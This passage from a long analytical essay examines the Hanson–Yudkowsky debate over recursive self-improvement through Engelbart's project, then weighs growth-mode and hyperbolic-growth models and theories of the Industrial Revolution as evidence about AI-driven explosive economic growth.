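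A team could try to do more of the work itself. Engelbart depended on other companies for his chips and electricity, and he could not improve either by improving his software. Yudkowsky thought that even if Engelbart had made his own chips and generated his own power, using computers to make computers would not have given him a k above 1, because too much of the work was still human thinking. The outside world had perhaps a thousand times as many people to do that thinking.

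Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about why Engelbart's team didn't take off. Hanson said good tools need countless small insights from a large community, and Yudkowsky said they need the labour of thousands or millions of engineers. They disagreed about whether an AI could do that work itself. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "a different story" if the tool were a mind that could automate more and more of the rest of the world's thinking. Hanson saw no reason to expect one project's AI to match everyone else's efforts, particularly when everyone else would have computers too.

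### Did the tools make the toolmakers better?

At one point Yudkowsky supposed that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems. Hanson found this hard to believe, and asked whether an office worker with modern software was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?"

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a 10% gain in intelligence, which was what Engelbart had hoped for, and agreed that computers help far more with some particular tasks. He said the gain that mattered was the one people could reinvest in making better tools, and that office work hardly counted. He pointed out that some programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor that people can use without a mouse. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

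Hanson is surely right that 10% is too low for programming. A programmer who had to punch instructions onto cards and wait hours for the results would get much less done than one who could test a change within seconds. But a large gain can come about in different ways. Suppose programmers are now ten times as productive as they once were. One invention might have produced the whole gain and led to nothing more, in which case k is zero. Or a first invention might have doubled their productivity, with a long series of further inventions, each building on the last, providing the rest. Productivity today is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing when the gains came and which of them depended on earlier ones.

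The mouse is also a favorable example for Yudkowsky's argument, because pointing is a small part of programming. Compilers, debuggers and shared files, which Engelbart's team also used and built, would be a harder test of it. When the programmers used the old NLS to write the PDP-10 version, they were reinvesting an earlier gain.

Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky called a change "recursive" only if it altered the mind itself, when people have often learned to change things that were previously fixed and each time gained more ways to improve everything else. Yudkowsky answered with a ladder of causes. Evolution, which designed the brain, is at the top. Below it are the brain's own ways of processing information, then methods such as science, then ordinary knowledge, and finally particular problems such as building a bridge. A change near the top affects everything beneath it. A computer mouse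 helps near the bottom, but Yudkowsky thought that if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, there might have been "a situation on our hands".

A change near the top plausibly has wider effects, but it is unclear how much it achieves, because improvements there may also be much harder to find, as Eurisko's were.

### The view that Engelbart succeeded

Some readers of the original posts thought the whole discussion started from a mistake. They thought Engelbart's plan had worked, because people now use computers to design computers. Nobody could lay out a modern chip with billions of transistors by hand, and programmers use existing software to write its replacements.

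Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He wrote that some uses of computers to improve computers came close to a repeatable cycle, and that the mouse, at least, had spread worldwide. But he described the result as a broad, slow cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth. No individual, company or country held a lasting lead in computing and used it to gain control of everything else.

On this reading, Engelbart was right that tools can help make better tools, but the loop ran through a whole industry, with each firm buying most of what it needed from others. That supports Hanson's view that gains do not stay local. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because the computer industry also grew by hiring people and spending money, and some of its progress would have happened even if no computer had helped design another.

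An advantage can also stay small without spreading completely. Yudkowsky mentioned the investor Warren Buffett, who earned better returns than the economy as a whole for many years and became very rich without owning the economy. A toolmaking firm that kept an advantage of a few percent to itself might do equally well without threatening anyone.

### What one case can show

Engelbart's project was only a partial trial of the UberTool plan. UberTool would keep its best work secret, whereas Engelbart showed his in public and later supplied it to other organisations. Hanson also noted that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. The team's failure to do so is therefore weak evidence against the plan. Its failure to become radically productive is better evidence, but Hanson had no measurements of the team's work and inferred this from how things turned out.

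He also wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. That is a little too simple, because money kept coming in but increasingly paid for applications. Whatever its k, an UberTool would have failed too if its investors had made it spend its time serving customers.

The project also stopped too early for anyone to estimate k from its results. Suppose the 1968 system counts as the first improvement and the versions in place by 1971 and 1976 as two rounds of feedback. The total after two rounds would be 2.7 units with a k of 0.9 and 3.3 with a k of 1.1. The first process dies out and the second grows without limit, but nobody could have distinguished them using a record of three systems that did different things. This count is crude, since the team made small improvements all the time, but nobody kept the figures needed for a finer one.

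A more basic problem is that Engelbart's failure is weak evidence for either Hanson's theory or Yudkowsky's over the other, because both predict it. If a reader initially gives each theory a 50% chance of being right, and failure was 99% likely on Hanson's and 95% likely on Yudkowsky's, then learning of the failure should raise the reader's confidence in Hanson's only to about 51%. The percentages are invented, but any two close to 100% give much the same answer.

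Neither man made his prediction in advance. Hanson chose Engelbart from all the inventors in history when he already knew the outcome, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was explaining it in hindsight. The case is evidence against the view that foresight, talent and tools that improve one another are enough for a small group to outpace the rest of the world, but it can't show what happens when the tools do most of the inventing.

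### Later versions of the argument

Hanson has kept to his position, though he no longer rests it mainly on Engelbart. He has argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts, so there is no single place where one project could improve it all at once. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) he argued that a technology rarely arrives in one big jump, is rarely useful almost everywhere and rarely stays its inventors' secret for long. A local takeoff would need all three. The blog post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him as doubting that being "better" has the kind of "lumpy conceptual essence" that one discovery could capture.

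In *Foom Update*, from 2022, Hanson wrote that recent AI systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement and that the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He called this weak evidence, since he thought that very advanced AI was still a long way off. The first observation soon became outdated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that by 2025 and 2026 could write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files, at the company that develops them. It would take measurement to tell whether this work feeds back into AI progress strongly enough to matter, and Hanson's argument from thousands of small insights doesn't require that feedback to be zero.

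The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson when the debate appeared as a book. He wrote for Econlib (2013) that even if intelligent creatures could repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, he would expect the gains to keep shrinking. Gains do shrink when k is below 1, but they can still add up to a lot. At a k of 0.9, the total is ten times the first gain. If the gains shrank more slowly, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit, though very slowly.

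Yudkowsky has also revised his view in a way that makes Engelbart less relevant. He later said he had been surprised by how simple AI systems could be and how quickly they improved when developers gave them more computing power. He could now imagine systems reaching human level or somewhat beyond without the recursive self-improvement he had told Hanson would be necessary. If so, capabilities could rise quickly even though the systems did little to improve themselves, and a low k in a human laboratory would not rule this out. It is also hard to judge which man predicted better, because a critic who could choose from everything they had written might easily pick only their best or worst predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to avoid this problem by using only the debate book.

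Recent research still distinguishes a single gain from one that leads to more. The title of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows a term from nuclear reactors. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps build a successor that can achieve a similar improvement with fewer resources, or a larger one with the same resources and information. Gains count as recursive self-improvement only if they continue from each system to the one it helps build. An optimising compiler that speeds up once would fail this test. Applying the test to NLS would require knowing how much work each version took and how large an improvement it made.

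*From Grind to Grasp* also allows that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if more people work in parallel and share what they learn. This is close to Hanson's picture of a large community. Progress can then accelerate across a whole field even if no single system in it gets better at improving itself.

Engelbart now appears mostly in discussions of how people and AI work together. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of that field, treats him as one of its founders and describes his framework as a way of increasing what a person can do. You On AI's *The Bootstrapping Paradox*, an undated and unsigned web guide, comes closer to Hanson's question. It claims that bootstrapping makes systems that assist people improve faster than systems that replace them, and warns that the tools might come to improve faster than people can understand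 them. The warning may be sound, but Engelbart's project is poor evidence for the claim about speed, because he never compared his team with one trying to automate the same work.

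## The Industrial Revolution as evidence that growth can speed up again

Hanson doubts that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but since the late 1990s he has argued that the whole world economy could start growing far faster. He made the case in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised in 2000. It divides the human past into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate. World output doubled about every quarter of a million years while people foraged, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years under industry. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 60 times as fast as farming ones. After another jump of that size, output would double in weeks or months.

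Other writers see the same history as one long acceleration, in which a larger economy has always tended to grow faster. On that view, the Industrial Revolution was a steep part of a curve that was already bending upwards. Both accounts lead to forecasts of explosive growth within about a century, and both depend on guesses about the size of ancient populations.

### Two million years in 54 numbers

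Hanson took most of his data from Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, who had turned estimates of past population into estimates of past output. Most people used to live close to subsistence, so output roughly followed the number of people. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson preferred newer population figures, which put the total at about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million by 750,000 BC. Together, these sources gave him 54 data points.

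He then looked for a few exponential curves that would together reproduce this history. A fast-growing sector that starts small can have little effect on an economy's total output for a long time. Suppose farming produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while industry produces one unit and doubles every 15 years. After 50 years industry has grown tenfold but still makes up only 1% of the total. After about 150 years the two are equal, and soon the whole economy is growing at nearly industry's pace.

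A plain sum needed four curves to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious way of life. Hanson thought it was there only because the change from farming to industry had been more gradual than a sum allows. He preferred a formula that lets each transition be either sharp or gradual:

total = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old sector, y is the new one, and a measures how far they replace each other. If x is 100 and y is 1, the total is 101 when a = 1, the plain sum, and barely above 100 when a = 2. When a = 0.5, the total is 121, because the new sector also makes the old one more productive. In Hanson's best fit, a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry.

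| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred formula |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The plain sum and the preferred formula fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. But the plain sum implies that the industrial economy has already reached its full speed, doubling every 15 years, while the preferred formula implies that the world is still partway through a slow transition to a doubling time of about six years.

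### From fifteen years to a few weeks

To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. The new doubling time is then the industrial one divided by an earlier speed-up:

| Industrial doubling time | Divided by 60 | Divided by 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (5,479 days) | 91 days | 22 days |
| 6 years (2,192 days) | 37 days | 9 days |

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that an economy doubling every 15 years or so would soon double in "a week to a month". That range is much closer to the 6-year row than to the 15-year row, which gives three weeks to three months.

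The six-year row is inconsistent, because the figure of 60 already assumes a 15-year doubling time (900 divided by 15). If industry's doubling time is six years, its speed-up over farming was 150, and dividing six years by 150 gives 15 days. *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Finney, 2004), a mailing-list post by the programmer Hal Finney, reproduces an essay in which Hanson used six years throughout and forecast a doubling time of seven to sixteen days.

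He also wrote that if the change were as gradual as the one to industry, and the world economy grew by 6% in 2040, it might grow by 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. He warned that wages could fall along with the price of machines, and that people who waited for proof might not have time to find another source of income.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting doublings. In the 2000 revision, output had already doubled more often under industry than under foraging or farming, so this method gave a date of 1976 or 1996, both in the past. Counting only the growth of the dominant sector moved the date to 2067 or 2075. The data give no reason to prefer either way of counting.

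### How much two speed-ups can support

History contains only two jumps in the growth of output. If each jump is an independent draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next is equally likely to be smaller than both, between them, or larger than both. So even if another jump comes, it has a two in three chance of falling outside the range of 60 to 250.

Hanson adds a third case, from before humans existed. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so foraging economies grew roughly 150 times as fast as brains had. That is close to the other ratios, but he concedes that brain size and economic output are not directly comparable.

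The forecast also depends on which formula he uses. His preferred one gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which he called remarkably precise. The plain sum, which fits almost as well, gives a range from about 18 days to four years. An economy that doubled every four years would grow by about 19% a year. That would be extraordinary, but people would have far more time to react than if it doubled every fortnight.

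Hanson tested his method on the past. Using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The plain sum did respectably, but industry was already well under way by 1900, so this tested whether the method could extend a growth mode that had already begun. It is weak evidence on whether anyone in the farming era could have foreseen industry.

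Later growth has not matched the preferred formula, which predicted that industry would become the larger part of the economy in 2020, with the doubling time shrinking towards six years. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

Hanson grew more cautious as he revised the paper. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, but in the abstract of the December version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode. He has estimated a 25% to 50% chance that the series does not continue.

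### Growth that feeds on its own size

The rival account starts from a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this loop in 1993. A simplified version of his model has three parts.

1. Output is Y = A × Pᵅ, where A is the level of technology and P is the number of people. Land is fixed, so α is less than 1 and each extra farmer adds a little less than the one before.
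2. Income per person, Y/P, stays at subsistence. When people have more than that, more children survive until the surplus is gone.
3. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because each of them might invent something that everyone can copy. The growth rate of A is therefore c × P, where c is a constant.

Suppose α is one half. If income per person stays fixed, the population has to grow twice as fast as technology, at a rate of 2cP. Output grows at the same rate as population, so its growth rate is proportional to its size. This is called hyperbolic growth.

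Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a more general equation:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, when B is zero. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Kremer's loop is the case where B is 1.

Roodman's preferred estimate was 0.55, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019. At that value, each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take about 14, 9 and 6. Like improvements with a multiplier k below 1, these times form a shrinking series, which adds up to 20/(1 − 0.68), or about 63 years. Infinitely many doublings would fit into those 63 years, so output would become infinite on a definite date.

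In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

### Roodman's fit

David Roodman, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the model to see whether allowing for luck would remove the infinity. He took the mathematics from models of share prices. In some runs a plague or a bad climate delays progress by centuries, and in others the wheel is invented a thousand years early.

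Output still became infinite in Roodman's model. Starting from output in 2019, the median run exploded in 2047, and the chance that a run would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman did not believe that output would really become infinite. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, he pointed out that new ideas take time to spread and that an economy can run down its natural resources. When he added resource depletion to a simulation, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy may be much less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

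The model fit most of the record well, with actual output generally between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but it fit the Industrial Revolution badly. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it put actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high given what had come before. Three such results in a row would be unlikely if growth had been accelerating smoothly all along. This is the best evidence in Roodman's work for Hanson's view that something new began with industry.

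Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicted. For output to explode in 2047, it would have to double within about nine years of 2019, which means growing roughly 8% a year, but growth averaged less than 4% between 2000 and 2019. The forecast date has also moved later. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median was 2022.

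A list of doubling times in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* shows the slowdown. From the year 1000 onwards, successive doublings of world output took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next doubling, which ended in 1995, took 20 years.

### Why the loop broke, and how AI might repair it

The slowdown most likely happened because people stopped having more children as they got richer. The average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 by the late 2010s. Economists often explain this as parents choosing to have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Whatever the cause, extra output no longer produces extra people, so the second part of Kremer's model no longer holds. If the population levels off at P, technology improves at the constant rate cP and growth stops accelerating. If new ideas also get harder to find, growth slows.

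This explanation is incomplete. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing by an average of about 1.7% a year. Roodman thinks economists have no simple theory of why growth stayed so steady, and that the standard models produce constant growth only because economists assume it.

AI could restore the link between higher output and more minds producing ideas if machines did the work of people, because an economy can build machines as fast as it can pay for them. Suppose ideas come from P people and M machines that each do the work of one person, and technology improves at the rate c × (P + M), where c is a constant. If society spends a fixed share of output on the machines, doubling output doubles M. With 100 people and one machine, that raises the total from 101 to 102, and technology improves only about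 1% faster. With 100 people and 1,000 machines, it raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100, and technology improves almost twice as fast.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, examined this possibility in a 2021 report on whether AI could drive explosive growth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that in most growth models, fully automating both research and the production of goods leads to explosive growth. Growth can start accelerating before full automation if automation spreads faster than it has in the past. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would probably be enough for explosive growth.

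Growth could explode even if ideas keep getting harder to find. To prevent an explosion, they would have to get harder so quickly that even unlimited machine researchers could not keep up, and Roodman's work gives some idea of how quickly that is. He uses a number, φ, for the effect of existing technology on new research. From American data for 1930 to 2015, he estimated φ at −3, which means that doubling the level of technology cuts the yield of a given research budget to an eighth. In his illustrative model, steady output remains unstable unless φ is below −9. At −9, the same doubling would cut the yield to 1/512.

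But that result assumes that every input, including labour but not natural resources, grows when output does. If some necessary work still requires people, the number of people can limit overall growth. The argument therefore depends on the claim that AI will replace nearly all human work, and long-run growth data cannot show whether it will.

### The quality of the ancient data

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studied early growth as a hobby, thinks the record is too poor to support the smooth curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at several archaeological datasets and found very little sign that growth rates before industry had risen in proportion to the size of the economy. A one-off change around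 the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well.

Errors in ancient population estimates can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which is close to the usual estimates. The population then doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth sped up. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed. A database that Roodman used gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for AD 1.

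Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history is the source of many standard figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output figures are even less reliable. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year for everyone in 10,000 BC, and before 1500 he filled the gaps between estimates by assuming that income rose with population. De Long had inferred early incomes from the relationship between population growth and income from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. The economic historian Angus Maddison later published estimates in which income per person fell slightly over the first millennium, from $467 to $453, whereas De Long's method had it rising from $404 to $494.

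AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy, but it uses De Long's series, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Hanson's foraging mode has the same weakness. Roodman checked the source for the estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC and found that its own figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had written the paper, and Weiss readily assumed that it contained an error. The figure of 10,000 people for two million years ago comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the population at the time. Hanson's ratio is not very sensitive to this figure, however. If there were 100,000 people, the foraging population doubled about every 370,000 years instead of every 230,000,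 and growth under farming was roughly 400 times as fast as under foraging, instead of 250.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and a sequence of three exponentials fits that period badly. The sequence also has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel's favourite alternative was messier than Hanson's, with no clean growth rate in any early era but a rough limit on how fast each could grow.

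In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. Any B above zero is enough for an explosion, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He agreed that growth might speed up in separate episodes, and he thought it quite possible that all of them were over. But he didn't think this made an explosion much less likely. If each new growth mode is a hundred or more times as fast as the last and goes through a similar number of doublings, each mode is shorter than the one before, and the sequence also runs towards infinity.

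Karnofsky likewise thought that replacing the smooth account with Hanson's would only somewhat weaken his forecast of a possible explosion this century. That seems right, but Garfinkel's doubt applies to Hanson's account as well. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event and the earlier record is mostly guesswork, only one speed-up is well documented, and one case cannot show how often speed-ups happen or how large they tend to be.

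### What might cause the next speed-up

Neither account of the past requires the next speed-up to come from AI. Hanson wrote in 2004 that economists were "still pretty ignorant" about what had caused the earlier speed-ups. He noticed that fire, writing, the printing press, steam engines and electricity had not produced new growth modes of their own, so even a very important invention can easily leave the long-run growth rate unchanged.

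He singled out thinking machines mainly by elimination. Energy, farming, mining and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would add little to total output. About two thirds of income goes to wages, so labour is the one input whose replacement could greatly increase output. This is an inside view, and the argument would be equally strong if farming had never sped up growth. In 2004 he expected the replacement to come from brain emulations, because he thought ordinary AI software might take centuries.

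In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argued that an intelligence explosion is only one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops. For example, denser cities produce more inventions, some of which allow denser cities. Very few loops have ever changed the growth rate of the whole economy, so he wanted strong reasons for singling out the one in which intelligence improves itself.

His own candidate does not depend on such a loop. Factories can already produce equipment worth as much as themselves within weeks or months, but new equipment is of little use without workers, who take decades to raise. If factories could also make the workers, output would grow in proportion to capital, and the economy might double every month or so. This argument has an advantage over the city example because it rests on an observed rate of production. But it still assumes that factories could keep up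 that pace while the whole economy, including mines and power stations, grew just as fast.

When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he pointed out that Hanson had argued nearly the opposite in another paper. Hanson had concluded there that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and that a single new technology was unlikely to push it quickly into very fast growth. One could reconcile the two by saying that computers helped workers while the new machines would replace them, but the forecast then depends on complete replacement, as Davidson's does.

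William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for early signs that such a change had begun. If computers were on their way to replacing other inputs, productivity growth should be speeding up and owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded in a paper whose final version appeared in 2021 that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI systems, so they are better evidence about the computer age than about what followed it.

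Economists had not settled the matter by 2026. The July statement is compatible with either account of long-run growth. Clancy doubts the precedent because of what he believes caused the Industrial Revolution.

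## The Industrial Revolution as evidence that breadth matters more than research

The causes of the Industrial Revolution also matter to some forecasters who expect AI to produce explosive growth but doubt that research will drive it. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett developed this view around Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in 2025, when they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu told him that talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

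Besiroglu said that physical power increased enormously during the Industrial Revolution, but that farming, transport, law, finance and cities were changing at the same time, and that growth came from all of these changes together. He expects very capable AI to be one part of a similarly broad change. Mechanize would profit from such a change, and Patel disclosed that he had invested in the company.

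The comparison has an obvious weakness, because intelligence, unlike horsepower, can be used to draft laws and plan railways, so it might bring about the other changes itself. Erdil answers that people have to build and test things as well as think of them. The idea behind the light bulb is simple, since anything hot enough glows, but Edison had to try a great many filaments. American homes then had no electricity, so he also had to build power stations and run lines to the houses. Greater intelligence might have helped him find the filament sooner, but the houses would still have needed wiring.

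Patel and his guests used "explosive growth" to mean growth of more than 30% a year, which doubles an economy in under three years. Eighteenth-century Britain grew far more slowly. Erdil remarked that "the Industrial Revolution is very slow" and thought China around 2000 gave a better idea of how explosive growth might feel. He and Besiroglu use the Industrial Revolution to show what has to change, and base their estimate of the speed on other evidence.

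### How much growth comes from research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett start with American labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that growth came from giving workers more capital, such as buildings and machines. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after counting extra labour and capital. They credit research and development with half of those 0.8 points, or about a fifth of all labour productivity growth. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods account for much of the other half.

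This way of counting probably understates the contribution of research. When someone invents a better machine, firms buy more machines, and this method counts those purchases as a contribution from capital rather than research. In the standard growth model, if workers receive 60% of income, 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth from research eventually adds 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 points, to the growth of output per worker. Research would then explain about 35% of the total, well over a fifth but still a minority.

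Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour across the economy raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. If these ratios held for large changes, ten times as much labour would roughly quadruple output, while ten times as much research would raise it by about a third.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Erdil and Barnett say that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Adding 1% to research labour therefore takes about a twentieth as many workers as adding 1% to labour in general, and produces a fifth of the gain, so each extra worker adds roughly four times as much in research. The first AI workers might do the most good in laboratories, at least until there were so many that each extra one added much less. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research goes to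 people other than the firm that pays for it. That is a good reason to expect firms to use AI elsewhere, but it doesn't show that society would gain more if they did.

They also expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it can take over research, because scientists do much more than reason. They judged that only six of 14 tasks performed by medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone. But medical scientists handle toxic materials and tissue samples, whereas AI researchers work mostly at computers. Binder (2026) wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Coding is only part of their job, but this is some evidence that AI research will not be the last work AI takes over.

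### What made Britain industrialise

The economic historian Robert Allen argues in an article for VoxEU that the famous inventions appeared in Britain because they were profitable there. Trade helped London grow from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700. The city outgrew its supply of firewood, and by the end of the sixteenth century wood cost twice as much as coal for the same heat. Londoners built houses with chimneys suited to coal, and ships brought it down the coast from Newcastle. Trade also raised British wages to the highest level in the world. A machine that burned coal to save labour was therefore more likely to make money in Britain than anywhere else.

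Allen's best evidence is that English technology did poorly in France even though the French had it and their government wanted it to succeed. In 1771 John Holker, an Englishman working for the French government, smuggled a spinning jenny (a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once) into France. By the late 1780s England had more than 20,000 jennies and France had 900, because French labour was too cheap for the machine to be worth buying. An English-style ironworks in Burgundy had enough money, adequate raw materials and experienced English engineers, but failed because coal cost too much.

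Some historians dispute the part of Allen's explanation that attributes mechanisation to high wages. They think that factory owners mechanised to use the cheap labour of women and children.

If Allen is right, relative prices will largely determine where AI spreads and what uses people invent for it. A system that can do a clerk's job could spread quickly at a tenth of the clerk's wage but will change little at twice the wage. This favours Erdil and Barnett, because the gains depend on thousands of firms finding it worthwhile to switch. But Allen also gives coal, a single cheap input, a larger role than Besiroglu gives horsepower, and cheap AI might affect as many industries as cheap coal did.

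Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 economics prize, puts more weight on knowledge. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains his distinction between knowing how to make something work and knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly knew how but not why, so they wasted effort on alchemy and perpetual motion, and useful inventions led to few others. Later, the two kinds of knowledge began to improve each other. For example, engineers who understood air pressure and vacuums could make better steam engines.

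On this account, research keeps the other improvements from running out, so even slow scientific progress might be essential to growth if it accounted for only a small part of any one year's increase. The Nobel article says AI could strengthen the exchange between the two kinds of knowledge, and Kishtainy similarly describes AI as a new method of invention.

Mokyr's theory fits some inventions better than others. Econlib describes James Hargreaves, inventor of the spinning jenny, as a tinkerer who made small mechanical improvements without relying on scientific principles. Science may better explain why growth continued than why it began. Mokyr also stresses that Britain had many artisans and engineers who could turn a design into something people would buy, which is close to Erdil's point about Edison.

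Mokyr also gives institutions part of the credit. New machines make some people poorer, and those people try to stop the machines. He thinks Parliament helped by giving interest groups a place to bargain and making it harder for the privileged to block change. If that was decisive, the effects of AI will depend heavily on licensing rules, courts and politics, and will differ from country to country. Erdil, who sees regulation as the main obstacle, told Patel that the fastest growth would probably follow the borders of legal jurisdictions. But the French jennies suggest that the institutional explanation has limits, because the state promoted them and they still didn't pay.

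All of these accounts support Besiroglu's claim that raw power alone did not cause industrialisation. They give less support to the claim that research is a minor cause, and Mokyr's account nearly contradicts it.

### Engines that pumped coal mines

Industrialisation did have loops in which a technology helped to improve or supply itself. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners dig more coal to fuel more engines. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts the engine's efficiency at 0.5%. This waste of fuel mattered least at coal mines, where fuel was cheapest.

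The loop was slow to start. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project, a history website, an engine was still "a great rarity" in 1756, when William Brown began building them near Newcastle. He supervised 24 over the next two decades.

A rough calculation shows why such a loop can be weak. Suppose that pumping makes up a tenth of the cost of coal, and coal makes up half the cost of pumping. An invention that makes pumping 10% cheaper then lowers the price of coal by 1%, which makes pumping another 0.5% cheaper. The feedback multiplier k is 0.05, so the loop adds only about a twentieth to the original gain. This calculation leaves out a larger benefit, access to coal that would otherwise have stayed under water. That benefit was also limited, because each mine still needed shafts, miners and customers.

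The fuel figures show how quickly the engines themselves improved. Allen gives the first and fourth amounts of coal in the table. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports the engineer John Smeaton's tests, and *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) gives the figure for steamships. The efficiencies are approximate and assume that a pound of coal contains about five horsepower-hours of energy.

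| Date | Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1700s | Early steam engines | 45 lb | 0.4% |
| 1770s | Smeaton's best Newcomen engine | 17.6 lb | 1.1% |
| 1770s | Watt's engine | 8.8 lb | 2.3% |
| Mid-1800s | Efficient engines | 2 lb | 10% |
| 1860s | Typical ocean steamship | 5 lb | 4% |

If the first figure dates from 1712, fuel efficiency doubled about every 27 years until Watt's engine in the mid-1770s, then about every 35 years until 1850. The dates are rough, but the figures show no sign that each improvement made the next come sooner. The steamships also show how far engines in ordinary use lagged behind the best ones.

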